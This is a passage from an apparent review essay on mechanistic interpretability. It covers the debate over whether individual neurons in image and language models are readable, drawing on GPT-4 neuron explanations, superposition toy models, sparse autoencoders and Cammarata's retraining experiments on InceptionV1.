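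The researchers also looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. They started with a random combination, or direction, asked GPT-4 to explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. This shows that GPT-4 can explain some directions well. But because the procedure adjusted the directions specifically to raise this score and left the neurons unchanged, the comparison doesn't establish that neurons are the wrong thing to study, or that GPT-2 computes with these directions.

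### Testing the best-scoring explanations

In September 2023, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere tested whether the high-scoring explanations were correct. They chose 300 neurons at random from those whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which should have been the project's best.

For each explanation, the researchers had another model, GPT-3.5, list words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. On average, 64% of these examples activated the neuron, a measure called precision. The researchers also searched a large collection of texts for words that activated the neuron. On average, 50% of those words fitted the explanation, a measure called recall.

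One neuron, explained as "days of the week", responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another. It also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Randomly chosen neurons did far worse on the same tests, so the explanations contained some information. But among these 300 neurons, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did not do better on the tests.

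Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose the neuron in the example above responds only to Paris, while its explanation is still "names of cities". The top passages all contain Paris, so the explanation fits them. Its mistake shows up only if another city happens to appear in one of the random passages, and the researchers used just five of those. If Rome appears in one passage in a thousand, the chance of catching the mistake with Rome is:

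1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Their own test is harder because it deliberately looks for the other cities. It may be a little too hard, since it counts any activation above zero. The curve detector 3b:379 also responded weakly to many images in which people could see no curve, and this test would count those responses against the label. A neuron's failure to respond to Thursday is more serious, because weak activations can't explain it.

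Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect GPT-2's output. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. The researchers can run the prompt again but give one neuron the activation it has when the prompt contains 2000. If that neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran similar tests on numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, changing both single neurons and groups of neurons.

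When researchers used GPT-4's explanations to choose neurons in GPT-2, the effect on most tasks was about the same as when they chose neurons at random. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better. For most of these tasks, the explanations would therefore have given almost no help in deciding which part of GPT-2 to edit.

But the researchers got much better results with a simpler method, which ignored the explanations and chose neurons that were highly active for the relevant words and much less active for others. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. GPT-2's neurons therefore carried usable information that was missing from GPT-4's explanations. Huang and colleagues still concluded that single neurons are not the best unit for studying causes, because they found no task where changing just one was enough. That is a fair objection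 to explaining a model one neuron at a time, but the neurons could still be meaningful, since several could each contribute to the same concept.

Vague wording was another problem. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta or mozzarella, so two careful people could disagree about whether it is right.

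### What a low score could mean

The 1.7% is often read as a fact about GPT-2's neurons. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review from July 2026, reports that the explanations did not capture the behaviour of the vast majority of neurons, then names polysemantic neurons as a further obstacle. But the score depends on the explainer and the simulator as well as on the neuron. In the passage about trains, a failure in any of the three could produce exactly the same score:

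| What goes wrong | Explanation | Real activations | Simulated activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer is too broad | "Names of cities" | Paris 10 | Paris 10, Rome 10 | 0.61 |
| The simulator overlooks a city | "Names of cities" | Paris 10, Rome 10 | Paris 10 | 0.61 |
| The neuron has a second job | "Paris" | Paris 10, trains 10 | Paris 10 | 0.61 |

All activations not listed are zero. Only the last row shows that the neuron is hard to explain, and all three neurons would fall below the cutoff of 0.7.

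Evidence suggests that all three problems affected the real scores. People's explanations scored higher than GPT-4's but still poorly, so GPT-4's explanations were only partly responsible for the low scores. Many of them were too broad, as in the first row. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger models were better simulators but still did not match human performance.

The scores also depended on the model being explained. When OpenAI's researchers changed that model's activation function but kept the same explainer and simulator, the scores improved. Scores fell sharply for larger models. This could mean that neurons in larger models mix more concepts, or that they respond to subtler things that GPT-4 in 2023 could not recognise. OpenAI warned that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for.

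The method also left out how a neuron affects the text that follows. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score well in either case without distinguishing between them. A neuron that helps predict a particular next word might activate on preceding words that look unrelated. An explainer that considers only those words would describe the neuron badly, even if its effect on the output is simple.

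Later methods try to fix some of these problems. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that sorts the passages activating a neuron into groups and explains each group separately. It would work much better for the neuron that responds to both Paris and trains, because it wouldn't need to fit both into one short phrase. But a neuron with five good explanations is still harder to use in a circuit than a neuron with one, so a better score wouldn't necessarily mean the network is easier to understand.

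*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes simple sanity checks for the measures people use to judge explanations, and finds that many common measures fail them. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues say that evaluations give unreliable results when they ask people to look only at the inputs with the highest activations. The same criticism applies to parts of the hand-made surveys, since someone sorting neurons quickly will usually look at the top images first.

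### Four results from different tests

The results for the two ends of InceptionV1, CLIP and GPT-2 XL differ in what the researchers sampled, who judged the neurons, and what a neuron had to do to pass:

| | Neurons | Judge | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, first five layers | All 1,056 | Researchers | Fits a family of similar neurons | Most, with many unclear cases in 3b |
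| InceptionV1, last layer | No stated sample | Researchers | Easily interpretable | Almost none |
| CLIP, last convolutional layer | 50 | Researchers | One understandable theme | 76% |
| GPT-2 XL, all layers | All 307,200 | GPT-4 | Score above about 0.7 | 1.7% |

The CLIP and GPT-2 results are the easiest to misread because both are percentages. A person who saw the Trump neuron respond weakly to Mike Pence could accept this as part of one theme, but a simulator given only the explanation "Donald Trump" might predict zero for Pence, which would lower the score. Conversely, GPT-4 might score well on a neuron for a common punctuation mark that a person would find too vague to count as understood.

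Researchers could separate the effect of the test from the effect of the network by judging 50 random GPT-2 neurons by hand, using the same categories as for CLIP, and scoring the CLIP neurons by simulation. Other researchers later applied simulation scoring to image models, and explanations from existing methods also scored poorly there, which suggests that the test accounts for part of the gap. But they used different explanations and models, so their results don't show how the 50 CLIP neurons would have scored.

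The same problem affects a comparison in Cammarata's 2026 essay. He compares the 1.7% from GPT-2 XL with a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles in a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Between the two estimates, the language model changed, the tools for explaining neurons improved, and the requirement changed from predicting activations to having one main job. Running the newer tools on GPT-2 XL would show how much of the increase comes from the method rather than the model.

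## How an obstacle named in 2020 became the standard view of the field

By the end of 2023, many researchers in mechanistic interpretability had stopped trying to interpret neurons directly and instead trained a second model on a network's activations and studied what it found. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge" for their programme, but they had also written that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. Later papers still described the challenge, but mostly without the earlier optimism about neurons.

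Two papers from Anthropic did much to bring this about. Olah, who had moved there from OpenAI, co-wrote both, and Cammarata co-wrote neither.

### A small model with more features than dimensions

The 2020 essay supported the idea of superposition with one circuit and a remark about geometry. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues set out to show that a trained network could store more features than it has dimensions. They knew of no earlier work that had shown this clearly.

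They avoided arguments about what a neuron detects by inventing the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

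W is a grid of weights in which each column is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, so the model uses the same direction to store a feature and to recover it. The term b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between output and input, with errors on important features counting for more.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the first feature has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of −1, and the constants are zero. Then h is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, at 0.6, h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Both results are correct. The model goes wrong only if both features are active. At these values, it would return 0.2 and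 0. Without the ReLU, it would also fail when only the first feature is active, because it would return −0.8 for the second.

Whether this is a good use of one dimension depends on how often the features are active together. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. The alternative is to store only the first feature and always guess the average value of the second. If both features matter equally, the average squared errors are:

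sharing the dimension: p² / 3

storing only the first feature: p / 3 − p² / 4

| How often each feature is active | Error from sharing | Error from storing one |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 50% of the time | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% of the time | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 1% of the time | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

With these weights, sharing is better when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time, and it has almost no downside for rare features.

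The trained models behaved in much the same way. A model with 20 features and five dimensions kept only the five most important features when all of them were always active. As the features became rarer, the model stored more than five, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complicated arrangements. The less important features were the first to share dimensions. A larger model with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results. Elhage and colleagues also found that, in some limited cases, a model could compute with features stored this way, for example by taking their absolute values.

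### What the toy model leaves open

These experiments answered the objection that networks might be unable to learn superposition. They don't show that InceptionV1 or a language model uses it, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

One difficulty is that the toy model starts with a list of separate features that outnumber its dimensions, and researchers disagree about whether photographs and text give a network anything like such a list.

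The features in the basic experiments are also unrelated to one another, so the toy model can only drop features or store unrelated ones together. A real network that runs short of neurons can also merge related features, so that one neuron covers many kinds of car. Cammarata now argues that InceptionV1 does this. The basic toy model can't show which option a real network would use.

The short list h isn't quite a layer of neurons either, because the model applies no activation function to it. Elhage and colleagues reserved the word "neuron" for units that the architecture makes special, for example by applying an activation function to them. Without such a feature, someone could rotate all the directions in h, adjust the next weights to match, and get a model with the same outputs whose individual units mean something different. The basic result therefore applies most directly to places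 like the running total that a language model carries from layer to layer. Elhage and colleagues also studied superposition in layers that do have special units.

Elhage and colleagues based their claims about real neurons on what they had seen in trained models. They wrote that neurons matching a single feature seemed rare in large language models, but that many early neurons in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors, clearly did match one.

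Popular accounts sometimes left out the second half. In *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the toy models to explain the cat-and-car neuron, and writes that deep in the middle of a network, "there's nothing representing 'dog'". His example comes from InceptionV1, where the same 2020 essay had described neurons for dog heads and the circuit that builds them, though his statement may be a fair summary of some language models.

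### Rating the neurons of a one-layer language model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, started from a much more negative position than the 2020 essay. They wrote in the introduction that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Their first example was the cat-and-car neuron, and another was a neuron in their own small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website).

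That model had a single layer of 512 neurons and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and compared the features it learned with the original neurons. Adam Jermyn, a coauthor, rated both without knowing which was which. The team divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them, to avoid judging a neuron by its strongest activations alone. Jermyn gave points for a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the activations and the effect on the next token.

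Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. According to Cammarata, the highest possible score was 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. Features also did better in an automatic test. Anthropic's model Claude read an explanation of each neuron or feature, then had to pick out the tokens that neuron or feature made more likely from a mix that included random ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

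Hiding the labels from Jermyn makes this a better comparison than most hand-made surveys of neurons. But Jermyn was the only rater and had helped develop the method that scored higher. A score of 0 could also mean either that a neuron has no simple explanation or that Jermyn missed it.

The choice of model matters more. Its 512 neurons had to handle a huge and varied collection of text, whereas InceptionV1 had about 10,000 neurons for 1,000 categories of image. If neurons respond to mixtures because there are too few of them, we should expect the worst mixtures in a model like this. Bricken and colleagues chose it because it took little compute to train and because they could calculate each feature's effect on the output almost directly. They thought their features would generalise, since other researchers had found readable directions in deeper models. That is a reason to expect readable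 directions in larger models, but it doesn't show that the neurons in those models are unreadable.

Some of the mixtures may also be less arbitrary than they look. One neuron responded to several languages other than English, and the team called this a sensible use of superposition because text is rarely in two languages at once. The neuron could also be described as responding to "text that isn't in English", which would fit Cammarata's idea that a crowded network learns coarser concepts. A mixture of citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is much harder to describe with a single phrase.

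### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder searches for the directions that superposition predicts: more of them than there are neurons, with only a few active at a time. It has one step that detects features and another that uses them to rebuild the network's activations:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ)

rebuilt x = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Here x is the list of neuron activations for one token, and fᵢ is the activation of learned feature i. The weights eᵢ detect the feature, dᵢ is its direction, and c and bᵢ are constants. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features for 512 neurons.

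Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the following total:

squared error in the rebuilt x + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The second part is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy each neuron separately and rebuild everything perfectly.

Suppose a network has two neurons, and their activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constant c is zero. It can rebuild the activations exactly in two ways:

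| Features used | Rebuilt activations | Sum of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) and 4 × (0, 1) | (3, 4) | 7 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 5 |

The penalty favours the single feature with an activation of 5. If these activations keep appearing, and only on Arabic texts, a person can label that feature "Arabic script".

The same example shows how the method can mislead. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the two neurons. If one neuron detects French and the other detects legal language, then (3, 4) is a French contract. Training the autoencoder would still favor a single feature for French contracts, even if every later part of the network uses the two properties separately. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University explains that the method starts from the assumption that networks store at least some features as overlapping directions. Finding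 readable features this way therefore isn't independent evidence that the network uses superposition.

Bricken and colleagues did look for independent evidence, in most detail for their Arabic script feature. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% at activations above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value made the model produce text that fitted the label. The autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, not the model's output, so these effects were an independent test of the feature. A second language model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

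No single neuron picked out Arabic. The feature drew noticeably on 27 neurons, and the team found only one neuron with any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, where it appeared once. This is good evidence that a direction can be meaningful even when the neurons behind it aren't obviously meaningful, although the team had picked features that were easy to check.

The tests came partly from the Circuits work. Bricken and colleagues, whose paper did the most to turn researchers away from studying individual neurons, cited the standards of causality, generality and purity from Cammarata's careful study of curve detectors. They also reused his method of weighting each activation by its size.

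### Why researchers adopted autoencoders

The Anthropic team had tried other solutions first. One was to train a language model that had no superposition, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, Bricken and colleagues described a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. The loss is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens the model still has to choose between:

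| When the neuron is on | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Only in A | ¼ × ln 1 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| In A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

Training favours the neuron that responds to two things because it gives a lower loss. The team concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a language model whose neurons each had one meaning.

The neuron in this example is also polysemantic without superposition, because the model has stored nothing extra for a later layer to recover. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other such cases.

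Standard methods for finding sparse directions, known as dictionary learning, already existed, but the team had trouble with overfitting. They also worried that a very powerful method might find directions the network itself could not use. An autoencoder resembles a layer of the network, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the network is. It was also simple enough to train on 8 billion data points.

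These technical reasons are respectable, and there was also a practical one. An autoencoder needs only a network's activations, not a list of concepts to look for, so other groups could apply it to their own models and get thousands of labelled features. This was attractive after years in which a few people had looked at neurons by hand.

The drawback was that researchers now studied an approximation. When the Anthropic team replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally got from that layer. With 131,072 features instead of 4,096, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against overinterpreting these figures, because explaining each further part of the remainder probably takes more features than the last. They had also found no satisfactory numerical test of whether an autoencoder was working, and relied partly on whether its features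 looked sensible.

By January 2025, new research was starting from the view that single neurons often fail to match single concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats this as established and calls sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, the most popular alternative. Its authors came from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, so the paper is good evidence of what the field believed. Sharkey and colleagues published the review in a journal that September.

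But the same review lists the limits of dictionary learning and questions whether the superposition hypothesis is valid. Researchers had agreed that neurons were a bad unit to study, but they agreed less about why.

A minority kept studying neurons throughout, and some of them reached favourable results before Cammarata did. In January 2026, nine months before his essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

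### Older doubts about single neurons

In 2020, Olah and colleagues argued against doubts about single neurons that began long before the Circuits work. Neuroscientists discussed in the 1960s whether brain cells respond to several things, and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in the early 1980s about what might cause this in artificial networks. Arora and colleagues trace the view that concepts need not line up with neurons to Paul Smolensky's 1986 work. Sharkey and colleagues cite the Circuits research for the same view, along with Hinton's work from 1981 and studies of image networks from 2015 and 2016.

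Similar evidence came from language models in 2021, when Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The texts that most strongly activated a neuron could suggest one clear meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. This problem, which was separate from superposition and didn't involve InceptionV1, meant that a convincing label for a neuron might describe only a property of the dataset.

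Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used a different method, sparse probing. They trained simple classifiers to detect a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. A property may have its own neuron if one is enough to detect it, or may be spread across several if detecting it takes more. They tested more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

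Gurnee and colleagues' clearest case of apparent superposition was the phrase "social security", which a model has to treat differently from "social" and "security" apart. Many neurons in early layers seemed to detect phrases like this almost perfectly, but when the researchers ran them on much more text, the neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from other text almost perfectly. In a simplified case, three neurons each have an activation of 4 for "social security", and each also reaches 6 for other phrases that the other two ignore. No single neuron identifies the phrase, but the sum is 12 for "social security" and at most 6 for anything else.

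This is better evidence for superposition than the car circuit was, because the researchers measured how well the combination of neurons worked. It bears on Cammarata's statement that nobody has published a second circuit with the right shape. Gurnee and colleagues showed that a researcher could recover the phrase by adding the neurons' activations but, as with the car circuit, not that a later neuron does so. They supported that step indirectly, by showing that early layers have the large weights and negative constants that such a scheme would need.

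The study's findings about neurons were also much more encouraging than its reputation might suggest. In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed to respond only to French text, or only to code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% but barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. InceptionV1 had shown the opposite pattern, with clear neurons in the early layers and confusing ones later.

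Gurnee and colleagues also warned that a feature isn't necessarily in superposition just because a probe needs several neurons to detect it. A model might identify a living female footballer by combining separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football", each with a clear meaning. A probe would do badly with only one of these neurons and well with all three, just as with "social security".

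### How far the Circuits work caused the later view

The Circuits work clearly contributed to the standard view by giving later papers their best-known example and the explanation that they went on to develop. In the history of the subject in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list the 2020 essay first among the sources for the observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. But they write that researchers also moved away from neurons because representations seemed to change from one layer to the next and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons, and they cite later work on language models for both reasons.

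If the team had described the cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector in 2020, researchers would probably still have become pessimistic about language models. Bricken and colleagues would have needed a different opening example, but they had one from their own model. Jermyn's median score would still have been 0, the neurons for "social security" would still have responded to other phrases, and GPT-4 would still have explained only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons by the most generous measure. Cammarata had started the project to explain GPT-2's neurons himself, so he may have done more to encourage that pessimism in 2023 than in 2020.

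Earlier beliefs affect how people read a bad score. Someone who already thinks neurons are tangled will attribute a score of 1.7% to the neurons, while someone who thinks they are readable will suspect the tools. Cammarata writes that the image-model evidence "convinced much of the field, including me". He says the field first studied networks directly, then "fell back" to second models because the networks looked tangled. If a network groups things arbitrarily, a researcher will learn almost nothing by studying a neuron more closely. Believing this could have discouraged people from checking whether the low scores came from poor methods. Cammarata's account is strong evidence of his own thinking but weaker evidence of other people's, and citations can't establish how many others reasoned as he did.

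One complaint behind the black-box view is that a network's numbers have no meaning a person could put into words. The Circuits work supported this complaint about single neurons, but it and the papers that followed opposed the same complaint about networks as a whole. Superposition is a theory about where the meaning is, so someone could accept everything in *Toy Models of Superposition* and still expect to understand a network completely once they had found the right directions. None of this work claimed to show whether anyone could predict a whole model's behaviour.

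Press coverage in October 2026 mostly missed this distinction. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, summarised the new essay as an argument that AI models "aren't indecipherable black boxes". *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's report, refers to tangled structures that people had long thought made networks opaque. The researchers who gave up on neurons had spent the previous three years publishing thousands of features they considered readable. Cammarata disagrees with them mainly about whether anyone needs a second model to find such features. A reader of the press coverage could easily conclude instead that researchers had considered networks impossible to understand until Cammarata changed his mind.

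## Retraining InceptionV1 to find out why its late layers were unreadable

The new readings of the cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit cover only a few units, but almost none of the roughly one thousand neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the people who studied them. Cammarata now blames the network's architecture for this rather than superposition. His evidence comes from training networks with newer parts, different sizes or one much narrower layer.

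### Newer parts with the same size and training data

In the main experiment, Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but used a newer architecture. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are "easily interpretable" and that the rest of the network is broadly readable too. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons, and in a layer that wide, 99% would leave about ten unexplained. Olah had written in 2020 that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and Cammarata calls the retrained model the first one he feels he mostly understands.

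DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the new network as ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, and mentions its residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. ConvNeXt also has larger filters than InceptionV1, a different way of keeping activations in a normal range, and a smoother activation function than ReLU. The experiment is good evidence that neither size nor training data made the old last layer unreadable, but because the two networks differ in several ways, it doesn't identify which part of the architecture did. Adding the new parts to InceptionV1 one at a time would help identify the cause.

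According to Leiphone, researchers used to estimate that people could understand about 5% of the original last layer, and new tools also raised the share of readable neurons in InceptionV1 considerably. Better tools therefore account for some of the difference between 5% and 99%. But the architecture must account for some of it too, because the deep layers were still messy when Cammarata retrained the original architecture.

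A person judges whether a neuron is "easily interpretable", and that may be easy to do in the last layer, which feeds directly into the choice between 1,000 categories. A neuron that responds to one breed of dog is simple to label. A fairer comparison would mix neurons from both networks and hide their origin from the rater, as Anthropic did when Jermyn rated neurons and autoencoder features.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, an earlier paper from 2023, reported that participants found none of the newer image models easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the original InceptionV1. The participants saw only a small set of pictures for each unit, so they may have missed things that Cammarata could find by following connections. Still, the result makes it harder to accept his broader view, reported by Leiphone, that better-performing models are easier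 to interpret.

### How a late layer could overflow

Cammarata writes that architectural problems "made later layers overflow". This can't simply mean that InceptionV1 had too few neurons, because a readable network of the same size exists. Residual connections suggest a possible mechanism. In InceptionV1, each layer's output replaces the output of the layer before. With residual connections, each block of layers adds its output to a running total:

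without residual connections: next = F(current)

with residual connections: next = current + F(current)

F is the calculation that the block performs. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons. Earlier layers have found 60 features that the final classification needs, and this layer has to find 70 more. Without residual connections, the layer must pass on the 60 old features as well, so it has to represent 130 features with 100 neurons. With residual connections, the old features can stay in the running total, so the layer's 100 neurons only have to represent the 70 new ones.

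Poor training of the early layers could make this worse. The signal that adjusts their weights travels back through all the later layers. If each of 20 layers passed on only 80% of it, the first layer would receive 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Residual connections give the signal a more direct route. Without them, early layers may learn too little, so late layers have to compute more. The OpenAI team had already suspected in 2020 that training signals reached InceptionV1's first layer poorly.

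These examples show how a late layer could overflow, but they don't show that InceptionV1's late layers did. One way to check would be to count how many late neurons mostly repeat features from the previous layer.

Residual connections might also move superposition into the running total, where Linsefors expects to find it. A network could therefore have readable neurons and still use superposition in the running total that connects them.

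### Horizontal bands in the last layer

Researchers already had evidence that architecture affects what the last layer learns. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues, including Cammarata, looked at the weights leading into the final convolutional layer of several image networks. For each neuron, they reduced the input channels to three and displayed these as red, green and blue. In InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the weights formed horizontal stripes.

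InceptionV1 and ResNet50 use global average pooling, which averages each channel over every position in the image before the final classification. If a channel has 49 positions and an activation of 49 at just one of them, the average is 1 wherever that position is, so the location is lost. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a short summary of the article, the researchers suggested that networks learn the stripes to preserve vertical information. For example, a neuron could have positive weights from a sky detector in the top row of its grid and from a grass detector in the bottom row. Its average activation would then still show that the sky was above the grass. Global average pooling can't be the only cause, because VGG19 has stripes too, although it pools only within small patches and so keeps more of the vertical information.

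AlexNet doesn't use global average pooling either, but its last convolutional layer has no stripes. The next layer can treat each position differently, and *Weight Banding* reports that that layer's weights vary strongly with height in the image.

The stripes are a pattern in how the weights are arranged, not a measure of whether people can understand the neurons. ResNet50 has residual connections and still has stripes, so a lack of residual connections doesn't explain them. But the stripes suggest that pooling can shape the last layer's weights in ways that would puzzle someone looking only at that layer.

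### Networks across a 300-fold range of size

If neurons become mixed because a network has too few of them, smaller networks should be harder to read. Cammarata trained versions of the newer network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. Where a small version has one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, a larger version has separate neurons for more specific kinds.

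This is some of the essay's best evidence that superposition isn't the normal response to a shortage of neurons. It also fits a result from Anthropic's toy models. The basic versions had only unrelated features, but in further experiments with correlated features, a model short of space could merge them, as Cammarata's small networks apparently did.

However, a broad label fits a neuron's top images more easily than a narrow one. Suppose a dataset contains ten kinds of vehicle and a neuron in a small network responds to only four of them. The images that activate it most would all show vehicles, so a person might call it a vehicle neuron, but the label would be wrong for the other six kinds. The test that Huang and colleagues used on GPT-2 would catch this mistake, because it looks for examples that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron. A comparison of small and large networks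 should use a test like this, or the small ones may seem readable only because their labels are vague.

### Ten neurons in place of 480

Details of the most extreme experiment come only from press reports. According to Leiphone, Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because it has no residual connections, so information can't bypass it. Leiphone describes all 480 neurons as curve detectors, but the team's 2020 catalogue lists only ten curve detectors among them, alongside detectors for boundaries, fur and many other things.

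Leiphone reports that all ten remaining neurons were understandable, although one might expect the network to pack unrelated features into so few. Their roles were broader. One responded to curves and rings, replacing the ten detectors for curves at different orientations, and two responded to circular shapes.

The result supports Cammarata's claim that networks merge related features when they run short of neurons. It is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because superposition needs most features to be inactive at any one time. The curve detector 3b:379 has an activation above zero in about 11% of cases. If the layer's other features were active equally often, the average number active at once would be:

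480 × 0.11 ≈ 53

Ten neurons can't keep 53 active features apart, so even a supporter of superposition would expect the network to drop or merge most of them. A later layer with rarer features would be a fairer test. If each of 480 features were active 0.5% of the time, only two or three would usually be active together, and packing unrelated features into fewer neurons would be much more practical. A milder reduction, such as from 480 neurons to 240, would also make the test fairer.

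The ten neurons might hold more information together than their individual labels suggest. The curve-and-ring neuron responds to many orientations, so it can't indicate a curve's orientation by itself, but some combination of the ten might. To find out, someone could train a simple classifier to recover the original 480 features from the ten activations. If it could recover many more than ten, and later layers used them, the narrow layer would be using something like superposition even though its individual neurons are readable.

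### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Merging related features explains broad neurons, such as one for all cars. It doesn't explain neurons whose meanings seem to have nothing in common. Cammarata attributes most of these to recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to a related one, then from that pattern to another, as a tree's branches grow smaller branches. He gives an example from a language model:

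| Stage | Pattern the neuron responds to | Link to the previous pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "iy" | |
| 2 | "diy" | It contains the same letters |
| 3 | "do it yourself" | It means the same thing |

Each step makes sense, but the first and last patterns share no letters or meaning. Someone who saw only those two would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

Leiphone describes an image neuron that might first detect rapeseed flowers, then also respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields, and eventually green broccoli. These extensions follow different properties, so the neuron's responses form a branching tree.

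Cammarata traces the idea to a "forgotten subsection" of Goh and colleagues' 2021 article about CLIP, which described the conjoined neurons. He writes that he had not watched neurons grow during training at that time. He has since, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

Cammarata also applied the idea to InceptionV1's original architecture by retraining it. He chose the least readable neurons he could find and followed them through training. He reports that they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory". This is more persuasive than a few well-chosen examples would be because he started with the worst neurons, although he still had to decide what counts as reasonable.

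Even if he is right, the neurons may remain hard to use. A weight from the "iy" neuron to a later neuron might matter because of the letters, the phrase, or both, which is the same ambiguity that made polysemantic neurons a problem in 2020. But if the neuron grew step by step, a researcher who knows two of its meanings can look for a third near them, which wouldn't help if the network had packed features together arbitrarily.

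### Observations that could separate growth from superposition

Looking at a finished neuron often can't show whether it grew step by step or packs unrelated features together. The two explanations make different predictions about training and about which things end up sharing a neuron:

| Test | Recursive generalization | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the neuron during training | It responds to "diy" before "do it yourself" | It needs no intermediate pattern |
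| Remove "diy" from the training data | The neuron is less likely to reach "do it yourself" | Removing it should make little difference |
| Check how often its patterns occur together | They often occur in similar contexts | They rarely occur together |
| Train again from a different random start | Related patterns share neurons again | Many of the groupings change |

The most informative test would be to retrain the network on data that excludes the intermediate pattern, "diy". If the neuron still learned to respond to "do it yourself", the proposed chain would be wrong. Observing that the neuron learns "diy" first isn't enough, since that might happen only because "diy" is shorter or more common. The new network might also build a different neuron, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment many times.

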